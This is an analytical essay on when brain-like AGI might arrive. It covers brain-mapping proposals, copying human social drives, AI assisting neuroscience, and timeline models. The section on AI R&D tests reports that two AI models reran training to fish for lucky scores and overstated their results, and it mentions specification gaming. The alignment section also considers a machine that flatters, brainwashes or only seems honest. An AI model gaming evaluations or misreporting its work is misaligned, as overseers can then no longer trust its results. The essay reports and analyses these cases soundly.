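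Cortical learning therefore seems more likely than not to be understood before the innate drives, as Byrnes expects. Capable learners are commercially valuable and can come from either field, which is a stronger reason to expect this order than the complexity of the hypothalamus. Even a short gap could be serious. Byrnes assumes that once one group has brain-like AGI, others will have it within a year or two at most, and perhaps within months. If he is right, an account of human social drives that arrived three years after the learner would probably be too late to influence the first systems.

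### A plan to map the drives

Marblestone and Payne want to reduce that risk with wiring maps. In a proposal for IFP, they ask the US Congress for $30 million a year for five years to map the entire brains of five small mammals. Of the $150 million total, $50 million would go to microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million to staff, supplies and computing.

They chose the animals for their contrasting social lives. Two are laboratory mice, one male and one female. The others are a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs; a tree shrew, which is highly territorial; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies somewhat like those of ants. Marblestone and Payne hope that comparing them will show which parts of the reward circuitry all mammals share and which are linked to particular kinds of social behaviour.

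| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install the equipment and publish images of about 10 cubic millimetres of brain |
| 2 | A complete map of a male mouse's brain, with cell types and main neurotransmitters labelled |
| 3 | Label the reward circuits and release an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Add three more species and invite alignment researchers to search for steering circuits |
| 5 | Finish the data and open the facility to outside users |

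The second-year target is hard to believe given the slow progress so far, and $30 million per brain would leave almost nothing for proofreading. With that money, the project might produce very useful technology and a map of part of one mouse brain.

A cheaper plan would be to map only the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby regions. If those made up a fifth of a mouse's brain, the project would map about 100 cubic millimetres instead of 500. The map would miss much of the route by which learned ideas reach the steering circuits, because Byrnes places the thought assessors in the striatum. But it would still show how the innate circuits connect with one another, which hardly anyone has measured outside a few medically important cases such as hunger.

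The choice of species is also questionable. Voles and mole-rats differ in many ways besides their social lives, and with one brain from each, researchers couldn't tell differences between species from differences between individuals. It would be better to compare several prairie vole brains with several from a close relative that doesn't form pairs. Researchers would still have to activate or silence the cells in living animals, as Dulac's and Anderson's groups do, because a map can't show what a circuit does.

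Wiring could be less informative in the hypothalamus than elsewhere, because many of its cells communicate with neuropeptides, a kind of signalling molecule that the worm's wiring diagram didn't include. Byrnes says the maps would be much more useful if they also recorded which cells make these molecules and which have receptors for them. Expanded tissue can be labelled to show both, so the method suits the problem, though the maps may not be ready in time.

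### Could the maps speed up AI instead?

People who fear AGI have a reason to oppose brain-mapping projects, because a complete map of the mouse brain would include the cortex as well as the drives, and anyone could download it. Partial knowledge of the brain may also be enough to improve an AI system long before it is enough to explain compassion. Some investors are already interested in the cortex. The company Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists has said it wants to collect brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

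Byrnes would like the cortex to remain poorly understood for longer, but he supports brain mapping because he expects it to reveal much more about the drives than about cortical learning. He adds that having human brain maps before AGI would make whole-brain emulation more feasible. An emulated person would at least have familiar human motives, which might make the arrival of AGI easier to survive. He doesn't expect emulation to come first, since anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could build brain-like AGI sooner.

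Byrnes's case is weaker if Marblestone is right about training signals, because the circuits Byrnes considers safe to study would then also be the ones that make human learning efficient. A good map of them would help people build AI that learns better. Marblestone and Byrnes both support making these maps, but their reasons partly conflict. Liu's fly model learned better with separate pathways for reward and punishment, which gives some support to the worry that the maps would improve AI learning.

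A funder could lower the risk by starting with circuits for bonding, parenting and loneliness, and leaving the cortex and the signals that control its learning until later. That would lose some of the medical and scientific value of a whole-brain map. It also would not eliminate the risk, since parental drives probably affect what young animals learn as well as how adults treat them.

### Would human drives work in a machine?

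In Byrnes's model, experience can teach a learner what pleases other people, but the learner also needs a drive that makes pleasing them rewarding. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he therefore calls it a tempting mistake to think that raising an AGI in a loving family would be enough to make it kind.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers what would happen if engineers copied two human social drives, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when the friend seems to suffer. Approval Reward makes people enjoy believing that those they admire think well of them. Byrnes thinks it eventually makes them proud of being honest or helpful, even when nobody is watching. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or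 pick fights.

A powerful machine motivated only by sympathy might keep everyone permanently drugged. Adding a desire for approval is supposed to prevent this by making the machine care about people's wishes and its own character. But a machine that simply wanted admiration might flatter or brainwash people. Byrnes also expects it to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people's reactions reward it for how it comes across.

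Byrnes was unsure for a long time whether human decency depends on a balance of power. People often behave well partly because they might get caught, and a superintelligent system could be certain that it wouldn't get caught. But some people remain honest in private, and some rulers have held great power for decades without becoming monsters. Byrnes concludes that decent motives can survive a large difference in power, but only if the drives are set up in the right way.

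The machine would also have to direct its sympathy at the right things. Human brains seem to have innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving. These detectors make people care about one another, but sometimes also about teddy bears. Engineers could build similar detectors with existing methods, and could choose whose approval the machine seeks. It would be harder to identify which of the machine's learned patterns represent human emotions, so that the reward can respond to them. Byrnes leans towards letting the machine learn from videos of people and then looking inside it for those patterns.

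An animal's drives can easily misfire when its world changes. Caribou migrate when the days reach a certain length, but the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the animals keep to the old schedule and miss the best food. Chen and Macosko compare this to the human appetite for sugar, which was useful when sweet food was rare. An AGI with human drives would face a bigger change than in either of these cases, because it would have no childhood in a human body and might think far faster than the people around it.

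Chen and Macosko are still fairly hopeful about learning from biology. They note that AI companies usually train a model first and then adjust its behaviour with a reward based on people's ratings, whereas evolution gave animals many drives that keep one another in check. They suggest that AI alignment may be hard partly because artificial rewards are too simple. That is plausible, but evolution tuned those drives for survival and reproduction, and they produce cruelty as well as kindness.

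Byrnes's favourite plan is to copy only some of the brain's innate drives, aiming for a machine with the temperament of a blunt, truth-loving researcher. The machine would work out what to do about dangerous AI and explain the options to people. He says, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he likes the alternatives even less. Marblestone is more optimistic about studying the drives, though he also warns that even a perfect account of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

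## Can AI systems speed up neuroscience itself?

Most estimates so far assume that people will do the research. AI systems can already read papers, write models of circuits and correct some errors in brain maps. This could shorten *N*, the years neuroscience needs to supply the missing knowledge. But AI can't shorten the time mice take to mature, so how much time it saves overall depends on which steps in the research are slow.

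### Reading the papers

A person reading one paper a day would need 274 years to finish the 100,000 papers in Byrnes's overhang. A language model could read them far sooner. In *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, Yin and Cardona (2026) tried this on a smaller scale for the fruit fly. Starting from 114 hand-picked papers, their program followed citations to 20,126 papers, picked out 3,665 relevant ones and downloaded the 1,966 it could get for free. A language model then extracted 9,766 statements about what particular neurons do.

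Only 2,058 of those statements matched a cell type in the fly's wiring map, and together they covered 411 of about 9,000 types, or less than 5%. The literature covers more types than that, because nearly half of the relevant papers were behind paywalls and the program skipped experiments that affected several types at once. Still, reading papers faster can't supply the results of experiments nobody has done. The gap may matter less for the cortex, because it repeats a smaller set of cell types and because Byrnes is looking for a general algorithm rather than the job of every cell.

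### Proposing theories

Yin and Cardona then had a language model propose a function for each of the 9,000 types. They gave it each type's connections and the published functions of related neurons, but withheld anything published about the type itself. For the 488 types they checked, whose functions were known, the model's proposals resembled the published description of the right type more than descriptions of other types. Replacing the neurons' names with meaningless labels made little difference, so the model wasn't just remembering papers. Removing the related neurons' functions made the proposals much worse. For one little-studied feeding neuron, the model proposed only a vague role in choosing between left and right.

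One of the model's proposals was that a visual neuron called LoVPN responds to objects mainly when smell and other senses are quiet. Other researchers happened to test this, and reported in June 2026, after the model's release, that the neuron responded more strongly to light once they had removed the fly's antennae. The match is impressive, but it is one case out of thousands. The proposals also concern what circuits do, which is easier to guess from their neighbours than how they learn.

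In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski at Google tested whether AI can find the correct theory of a circuit when the answer is known. They used a simulated zebrafish larva that turns to follow moving stripes. A language model wrote hundreds of programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the larva's brain, building on the programs with the smallest errors. The best program's errors were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods. But the program did badly on a pattern of motion that the researchers had held back for testing, and it relied on connections that the circuit doesn't have.

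The researchers then repeated the search with information about which units connect and how the circuit is organised, but not how strong the connections are. The best program performed much better on the new motion. It also identified which connections excite and which inhibit, and its overall estimate of the connections was more than 30 times as accurate.

This is good evidence for Marblestone's plan, since the same AI search found a wrong theory without a wiring map and something close to the right one with one. But the circuit is tiny, the researchers could observe all of it, and its connections never change. Nobody has shown that the method works on a circuit that learns.

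A language model that writes theories might also inherit biases from its training data. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) raises this concern about systems like GeCCo, in which a language model writes theories of human behaviour as short programs and improves the ones that predict people's choices. Gershman has a similar worry about human theorists. But he argues that neuroscience's best ideas come from other fields. If he is right, a language model could have an advantage, because its training data includes a great deal of physics and engineering.

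### Choosing experiments

If AI could reliably predict results, laboratories could skip many experiments and concentrate on the informative ones. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced an early test of this ability, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each with a substantially different result. Language models and human experts then had to pick the real abstract. The 15 models averaged 81.4% and the 171 experts averaged 63.4%, while guessing would score 50%. Even experts who rated themselves highly on the topic scored only 66.2%.

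Each model's answer was the version of the abstract with the lower perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is. A model that gives each word in a passage a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the results, so they were also using the background and methods.

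It is less clear that the models understood the science. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), small language models trained on text in reverse order matched or beat the human experts on the same test, so picking up patterns in how scientists write may be enough to do well on it. Predictions can still be useful however a model makes them, and people and models tend to make different mistakes. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found that adding a person to a team of models always improved its predictions. But they deliberately used older models that were only slightly better than people, and a much stronger model might gain nothing from a human partner.

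Scores were much lower on a harder test, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which has 405 questions about recent experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. Some questions required a number or a written answer instead of a multiple-choice answer. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%.

The experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they thought nobody could predict without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models scored about 20% however predictable they thought a result was, so a laboratory can't safely skip an experiment based on their predictions. But the tests used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

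### Tracing and proofreading

AI has already saved a lot of labour in brain mapping. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent maps of zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron, thanks to faster microscopes and AI tracing. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion.

Proofreading suits machine learning because people have already made millions of corrections that a program can learn from. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program trained on such corrections. It joined fragments automatically, which did the equivalent of four person-years of proofreading and raised the completeness of a map's connections by 1.3 percentage points. That is useful but modest compared with the 44 person-years spent proofreading the map of the male fly.

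General-purpose AI models have done less well at this. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on identifying traced pieces, rejoining split neurons and spotting wrongly merged ones, and the best model did worse than experts. Nearly a year later, *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) found that most freely downloadable models did no better than chance without extra training, and many gave the same answer every time. Commercial models beat chance at correcting neurons.

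A program has to do far better than chance to be useful for proofreading brain maps. The FlyWire map took about three million edits, so even a program that got 99% of them right would leave 30,000 mistakes. Specialised programs such as PATHFINDER look more likely than general-purpose ones to remove the proofreading bottleneck soon.

### Inventing a learning algorithm

A theorist looking for the cortical learning algorithm has to do more than read and predict, because the right idea may not be in any paper. The closest available tests of the ability to come up with new ideas are from machine learning.

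AI agents can make progress when they have a clear score to improve. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents try to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a target, starting from 3,290. Most of the changes that worked were to the optimiser, which is part of the learning rule. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train a small image network quickly. Earlier models mainly shortened the training schedule, but Anthropic's Fable introduced new ideas.

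The research group Epoch AI set a more demanding test (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time, with no internet access, and told them to invent a better way to train a language model further. Epoch compared their results with those of a method that people had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if one ignores how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable achieved no real gain.

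Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to improve their scores by luck. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models' write-ups made the results look better and more original than they were, so people had to check everything. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method still couldn't fully match it, which suggests that they had trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

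This counts against expecting today's AI to discover the cortical learning algorithm by itself. But the evidence concerns only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reached a similar view of the trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

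### Why a proof is easier to check than a theory of the cortex

AI has done much better in mathematics. In November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, to which Byrnes had compared the search for the cortical learning algorithm. This is an encouraging precedent for his view that a long-standing puzzle may need only more thought.

Mathematicians can check a proof without doing an experiment, because each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, so an AI system can try many ideas and discard the wrong ones. If each check takes a minute, one computer can do 525,600 in a year, whereas a laboratory that needs a six-month animal experiment for each check can do two.

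No program can check a theory of the cortex in this way, because rival theories can fit the same published findings. Lueckmann and colleagues call this a "verification gap". Nobody knows the true mechanism in a real brain, so researchers can only compare models with one another. Lueckmann's team knew that their best-fitting program was wrong only because they had the simulated fish's complete circuit.

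Someone building AGI can test a learning algorithm without experimenting on mice, by training a program with it, but this is slower and less reliable than checking a proof. A method that works in a small network may fail in a large one. Luck can also make a useless method look good, as Fable's repeated runs showed.

### What AI can't hurry

If Byrnes is right that published papers are enough, all the remaining work can happen on computers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Once its models were good enough, an AI company could have many times that number of AI systems working on theories of the cortex. Neuroscience might then soon stop being a bottleneck, perhaps before anyone had finished mapping a mouse brain.

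If new data are needed, a minimum remains. Suppose a programme of research would take people ten years, of which *C* years are reading, analysis and proofreading and *P* years are physical work. If AI does the first part *s* times faster, the total becomes

*C*/*s* + *P*.

With *C* at 8, *P* at 2 and *s* at 20, the ten years shrink to 2.4. Making the AI another ten times faster saves only about four more months. If the physical work takes eight of the ten years, even infinitely fast AI saves only two. These numbers are invented, but physical work will take up a growing share of the total time as AI improves.

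The 2026 memo on whole-brain emulation, which also counted neuroscience's contributions to AI, tries to estimate how long it would take to emulate a human brain if superintelligent AI did all the thinking.

| Physical step | Memo's estimate | Would more equipment shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing, expanding, staining and imaging one cubic millimetre | 4 to 5 days | Hardly |
| Chemical preparation of a whole brain | Several weeks | No |
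| Imaging a human brain | One year with 16,000 microscopes | Yes; four times as many would take three months |
| Growing neurons in a dish to study how they change | 1 to 3 months per batch | No |
| One round of testing and improving the scanning method | 2 months, optimistically | Not much |
| Everything needed for a human emulation | 6 months at the very least, more likely over 12 | Only down to the minimum |

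These are rough figures that the author worked out with an AI model's help, and they are for a much bigger job than finding a learning rule. A hundred light-sheet microscopes of the kind described earlier could image a mouse brain in about 24 days, if engineers could give them enough resolution. Getting the method to work would probably take longer than the imaging.

Experiments on living animals also take a minimum amount of time, which the memo doesn't estimate. A mouse takes about two months to grow up, and the mice in the lever-pressing study trained for two weeks. A laboratory that has to breed its animals therefore needs at least two and a half months for each round of such an experiment. Independent experiments can run at the same time, but if each one depends on the result of the last, five rounds take more than a year, however clever the AI that designs them. Better designs could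 reduce the number of rounds, which may be AI's biggest contribution to laboratory work.

AI could speed up the experiment suggested earlier, to find where the error-like signals in mouse dendrites come from. Tracing the inputs to those dendrites might take six person-years of proofreading, nearly all of which AI could eventually do. Researchers would still have to train the mice, record from them, and prepare and photograph the tissue. Photographing one cubic millimetre took the MICrONS team six months.

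## What does each answer imply for when brain-like AGI could arrive?

The simplest timing model adds two things together:

arrival = date of discovery + time for engineering and training

Here, "the discovery" means finding the missing algorithm, by anyone and by any method. The cases below assume that engineering and training take two more years, which is about what Byrnes expects. They start at the beginning of 2027 and leave out any help from AI. The numbers are illustrative, except for the mouse map dates.

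### Three cases

In the first case, a theoretical insight is all that is missing, and somebody has a 5% chance of finding it each year. The chance that nobody has found it after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half when

*n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years.

The median date of discovery is therefore mid-2040, and brain-like AGI arrives in 2042. The insight has a one-in-four chance of coming within 5.6 years and the same chance of taking more than 27. Faster brain mapping doesn't change these estimates, because the theorists' work doesn't depend on a brain map.

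In the second case, theorists need a mouse connectome, which Wellcome estimates could be finished between 2033 and 2038. If interpretation starts only then and takes five years, brain-like AGI arrives between 2040 and 2045. Five years may be far too short, since researchers have had the worm's wiring for 40 years and still can't fully explain its behaviour. If interpretation takes 20 years, the range becomes 2055 to 2060. Theorists could start work on a partial map, which might make these dates earlier.

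In the third case, engineers find the algorithm through machine learning alone, so the estimated date doesn't depend on progress in neuroscience. If they have a 5% chance of success each year, the median date of discovery is again the middle of 2040.

If the map is ready in mid-2035, the middle of Wellcome's range, and interpreting it takes five years, brain-like AGI could arrive on the same date in all three cases. The cases differ in what would make it arrive sooner.

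| What is missing | Discovery | Arrival | Years gained if mapping is twice as fast | Years gained if theorists are twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insight | Mid-2040 | Mid-2042 | 0 | 6.8 |
| A mouse map and its interpretation | Mid-2040 | Mid-2042 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Nothing from neuroscience | Mid-2040 | Mid-2042 | 0 | 0 |

So nobody can tell from a forecast date alone what the forecaster thinks is causing the delay.

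### If nobody knows which case is right

If the three cases are equally likely to be right, mapping the brain twice as fast has a one-in-three chance of saving 4.25 years and a two-in-three chance of saving nothing. The average saving is 4.25 ÷ 3, or about 1.4 years.

All three routes could also work, in which case the first to succeed sets the date. The map then matters only if neither theorists nor engineers have succeeded by the time somebody has interpreted it. If each group has a 5% chance of success a year, the chance that neither has succeeded after 13.5 years is 0.95²⁷, or 25%. If mapping goes twice as fast, somebody will have interpreted the map after 9.25 years, when that chance is 39%. Brain-like AGI then arrives 1.3 years sooner on average, nearly the same as before.

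A map could also help without being essential. Suppose theorists have a 2% chance a year of succeeding without a map and a 10% chance with one. If the map arrives in mid-2035, the median wait is 13.4 years, almost exactly as long as in the pure-insight case. But in this case, doubling the speed of mapping shortens the wait to 10 years. This scenario is closer to Marblestone's argument that a map helps researchers choose between theories they already have.

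### The memo's estimates of what neuroscience adds

The 2026 memo on whole-brain emulation estimates how much neuroscience speeds up AI. Its central figure, from the appendix the author produced with an AI model's help, is that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, with a range of 1% to 10%. The author considers zero the most likely single value.

The 3% is based partly on the memo's count of past innovations and partly on spending. The memo puts AI research and development at $100 billion to $200 billion a year, and basic neuroscience relevant to computation at $2 billion to $4 billion, or about 2% of that. If neuroscience contributed much more than its share of spending, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not paying for more of it. This is weak evidence, because a company usually can't stop its competitors from using a basic discovery it paid for, so companies would underfund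 neuroscience even if it were very valuable to the industry as a whole.

If AGI is 15 years away and neuroscience supplies 3% of the progress towards it, doubling all of neuroscience would cut the wait to

15 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 14.6 years,

a saving of about five months.

The memo also considers a less gradual possibility, in which current methods stall because something fundamental is missing and neuroscientists find it first. It gives this a 20% chance per decade and assumes the discovery would bring AI five years sooner. The average gain is 0.2 × 5, or one year per decade, a gain of 10% instead of 3%. Doubling neuroscience would then shorten the same 15-year wait by about 16 months. The author calls these assumptions generous.

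Both estimates are for AGI of any kind, so they probably understate what neuroscience would contribute if language models fell short, which is the situation Byrnes and Marblestone are preparing for. For example, an average of 3% could mean neuroscience contributes 30% in the one case out of ten where current methods stall, and nothing in the other nine.

The memo then calculates that spending $100 million on brain emulation would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days for every year of the wait. This assumes that $100 million is about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending, which the memo now puts at $1 billion to $2 billion, half the total it used to support the 3% figure. With the larger total, the gain would be roughly half as big.

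### What Byrnes and Marblestone expect

In the January 2026 version of *Two subsystems*, Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years (2031 to 2051). He adds, with a "Shrug", that it could take fewer than 5 years or more than 25.

He gets this range by dividing the work into three parts: understanding the learning subsystem, understanding enough of the steering subsystem, and building the system. Most of the uncertainty comes from the first part. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he sees no good reason to rule out understanding the learning subsystem within 20 years, or even 5, but says it might take 100.

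Byrnes reminds people who find five years absurdly short that large language models didn't exist at the start of 2018 and that GPT-4 came out in 2023. He thinks the next kind of AI could develop even faster, because companies have already built the data centres and trained the engineers. But he doubts it will take less than five years, given the current state and recent pace of the research.

Byrnes says that brain-like AGI is "likely" to arrive in the next decade or two. The 5% illustration fits that view fairly well, giving a 34% chance of arrival within 10 years and 60% within 20 if engineering takes two years. This agreement doesn't support either number, since nobody has measured the yearly chance.

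Marblestone told Patel that his timelines for AI that transforms the world, whether or not it is brain-like, were perhaps "in the 10-year-ish range". He gave no calculation and said he was partly going by the spread of opinion among Patel's other guests. He was also waiting for something that looked more like the brain. If the methods behind AlphaZero had produced the abilities of GPT-5, he said, his theory and the evidence would have supported the same conclusion. Instead, those abilities came from a system that his knowledge of the brain hadn't led him to expect.

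He thinks finishing the maps within ten years would take "a really big push", with funding in the low billions of dollars. If the first mouse map came in 2035, theorists would have almost no time to interpret it before the AI he expects arrived. By his own dates, then, the maps would be useful mainly if AGI took longer than he expects.

### Does past failure lower the yearly chance?

If the chance of success stays at 5% a year, the expected wait never changes. After ten years of failure, the median is still 13.5 years away. Byrnes's forecasts have followed this pattern so far, since he gave a range of 5 to 25 years in both 2025 and 2026.

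A constant chance makes sense for a lottery, but researchers don't know how hard this problem is, and failure is some evidence that it is hard. Suppose the yearly chance is either 10%, if the problem is fairly easy, or 1%, if it is hard, and that the two seemed equally likely at the start. Numenta has been working on the problem for 21 years. If its work stands for a serious effort by the whole field, the chance of 21 failures in a row is 0.9²¹ = 11% for an easy problem and 0.99²¹ = 81% for a hard one. The probability that the problem is easy falls from 50% to

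0.11 ÷ (0.11 + 0.81) ≈ 12%.

But most of those years may have been poor tests, because computing was expensive and few people knew both neuroscience and machine learning. The next table shows how much the answer depends on this.

| What the 21 years count as | Chance that the problem is easy | Chance of discovery next year | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious effort | 50% | 5.5% | 17 years |
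| 5 years of serious effort | 38% | 4.4% | 26 years |
| 21 years of serious effort | 12% | 2.1% | 56 years |

Past failure should therefore lower the yearly chance, and giving it even a little weight moves the median towards the late end of Byrnes's range. The middle row seems the most reasonable, since Numenta was small and hardly anyone could train large networks of any kind until the 2010s. Better computers, better AI tools or many more researchers could raise the chance again.

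### Does cheap computing make the next decade special?

One argument for a higher chance is that researchers can now afford to train a system with as much computing as a brain does in growing up. It comes from the "lifetime anchor", one of several methods in a 2020 draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI might arrive. A brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes

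10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Cotra multiplied this by a factor centred on 1,000, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their biological counterparts. She gave the method only 5% of the weight in her forecast. One reason was that existing neural networks seemed to need far more training data than a human childhood provides. Another was that 10²⁴ operations cost only about $10 million in 2019, so if that were enough, somebody should already have built transformative AI.

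Byrnes replied in 2021 that people can't run an algorithm they don't know. He added that the data needs of today's networks don't apply to an algorithm that learns differently. Both replies depend on the cortex learning in a fundamentally different way, which he didn't try to prove there. If machine learning has already found something close to the brain's algorithm, Cotra's objections still hold.

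Byrnes also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. By his figures, chips performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would use about 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses 20 watts. That already makes the chips 10,000 times less efficient, and another factor of 1,000 would raise their power use to an implausible 200 megawatts. He expects the true factor to be below 1, because a programmer can write down what a circuit does instead of simulating its neurons.

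The cost of a full-scale test depends enormously on who is right. The commenter mentioned earlier put the price of a human lifetime of computing at $200,000 in 2025. At the same price per operation, the other estimates come to:

| Estimate | Operations | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess, a thousandth of GPT-4's training | 2 × 10²² | $13,000 |
| The commenter's human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | $200,000 |
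| Lifetime anchor without the extra factor | 10²⁴ | $670,000 |
| Lifetime anchor with the factor of 1,000 | 10²⁷ | $670 million |

The commenter concluded that the next ten years were an unusually likely time for a discovery, because researchers could run many experiments at this scale. A laboratory with $1 million could afford 5 of the commenter's full-scale tests in 2025, and 33 in 2030 if the price falls to $30,000 as the commenter expected. Even so, the commenter thought these considerations alone justified at most about a 25% chance of a discovery within ten years. Spread evenly, that is at most about 2.8% a year, less than the 5% in the illustration.

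The argument is strongest if a test is expensive but rapidly becoming affordable. If Byrnes's figure is right, a test would have cost about $200,000 even at Cotra's 2019 prices, which many laboratories could have paid. Cheap computing would then be a poor reason to expect the discovery soon, and the recent years of failure would be a stronger reason to doubt that it is close. Byrnes's low estimate therefore weakens an argument that would otherwise support his dates.

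### One discovery or several?

The 5% case treats the insight as a single event, but there may be several pieces to find. Suppose researchers have to find three in order, with a 15% chance each year of finding the next one. The average wait is 3 ÷ 0.15 = 20 years, the same as for a single discovery with a 5% yearly chance, but success in the first few years is much less likely.

| Chance of a complete algorithm within | One discovery, 5% a year | Three discoveries, 15% a year each |
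|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 23% | 3% |
| 10 years | 40% | 18% |
| 25 years | 72% | 75% |

If researchers discover the algorithm piece by piece, brain-like AGI is unlikely to arrive very early, but a forecast for the 2050s hardly changes. People would also have more warning, provided they recognised the first pieces.

Byrnes expects the arrival of the new kind of AI to look sudden. He thinks it could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, perhaps in a single training run. He describes the missing piece as a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". A commenter thought it unlikely that the brain's algorithm was simple enough for people to discover all at once, because reality usually turns out to have a lot of detail.

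The history of deep learning supports the commenter's view, since the perceptron, backpropagation and the transformer came decades apart. It also shows how gradual research can look sudden from outside, because the public noticed mainly the last step. Some pieces of the cortical algorithm may already be in the literature. If researchers had two of the three in this example, the median wait for the last would be only 4.3 years, but nobody can know how many pieces of the real algorithm are missing until they have all of it.

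### Would engineering take months or decades?

In the same 2021 reply to Cotra, Byrnes compared the engineering that would follow a discovery with the recent history of deep learning. AlexNet appeared in 2012. Google released its TensorFlow software for building networks in 2015, and its specialised chips followed in 2016. By 2019, seven years after AlexNet's striking result, the field had large-scale systems such as OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion weights. Byrnes guessed that a brain-like algorithm would take three to six years to scale up, because much of the equipment and expertise would carry over.

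Training takes time too. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with about 10²³ operations in 14 days. At the same rate, 10²⁴ operations would take 140 days, and the system would go through 30 years of experience about 80 times faster than a person does. Byrnes thought one or two full-length runs might be enough, after many smaller experiments.

The speed of 80 depends on splitting the work among many chips. A benchmark based on how quickly computers pass messages suggested that 2015 supercomputers couldn't quite run a brain at its natural speed. Byrnes replied that most connections in a brain are short, so most messages would stay within one chip. He estimated that traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the benchmark implied.

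Training time also depends on whether copies of a system can learn separately and then combine what they know. Byrnes imagined ten copies of a childlike AI, one reading about trucks, another watching a baking programme and a third building a sandcastle. If engineers could merge the results into one system, training would go much faster. A commenter saw no reason why they couldn't, since AlphaZero learned in hours by having huge numbers of copies play at ordinary speed. The commenter added that animals can't merge their brains, so we can't tell from them whether their learning algorithm would allow it. Byrnes agreed that parallel learning would help but didn't know how much, because some lessons have to come before others.

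If each run covers 30 years of experience at *s* times human speed, and a company needs two years of engineering and two full runs, the total is

2 + 2 × 30/*s* years.

This comes to 2.75 years at 80 times human speed, 8 years at 10 times, and 62 years at human speed. The last figure is very unlikely. It would apply if nobody could speed up the algorithm at all, even though chips are far faster than neurons. It might also apply if the system could learn only by handling real objects and talking to people in real time, but Byrnes expects videos, books and simulated worlds to provide nearly all the experience.

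His estimates have become shorter. In 2021 he thought there was a more than 25% chance that fewer than ten years would separate understanding the algorithm from having well-tested industrial systems. He now expects about two years, and in 2025 he suggested that a run from birth to adult ability might take a couple of weeks. He argues that anyone who expects a slow transition has to name a step that would stay slow despite hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

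If Marblestone is right that the cortex needs many training signals that switch on at different stages, a company could have the right learning rule and still have to find the right sequence of signals. Some mistakes might show up only late in training. Twenty consecutive full-length attempts of 140 days each would take 7.7 years. Two-week runs would cut that to about nine months, and the company could save more time by trying several sequences at once.

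The engineering therefore seems most likely to take a few years, though it could take a decade if the training signals are hard to find. In the insight case, engineering would make up 13% of the total wait if it took two years and 43% if it took ten.
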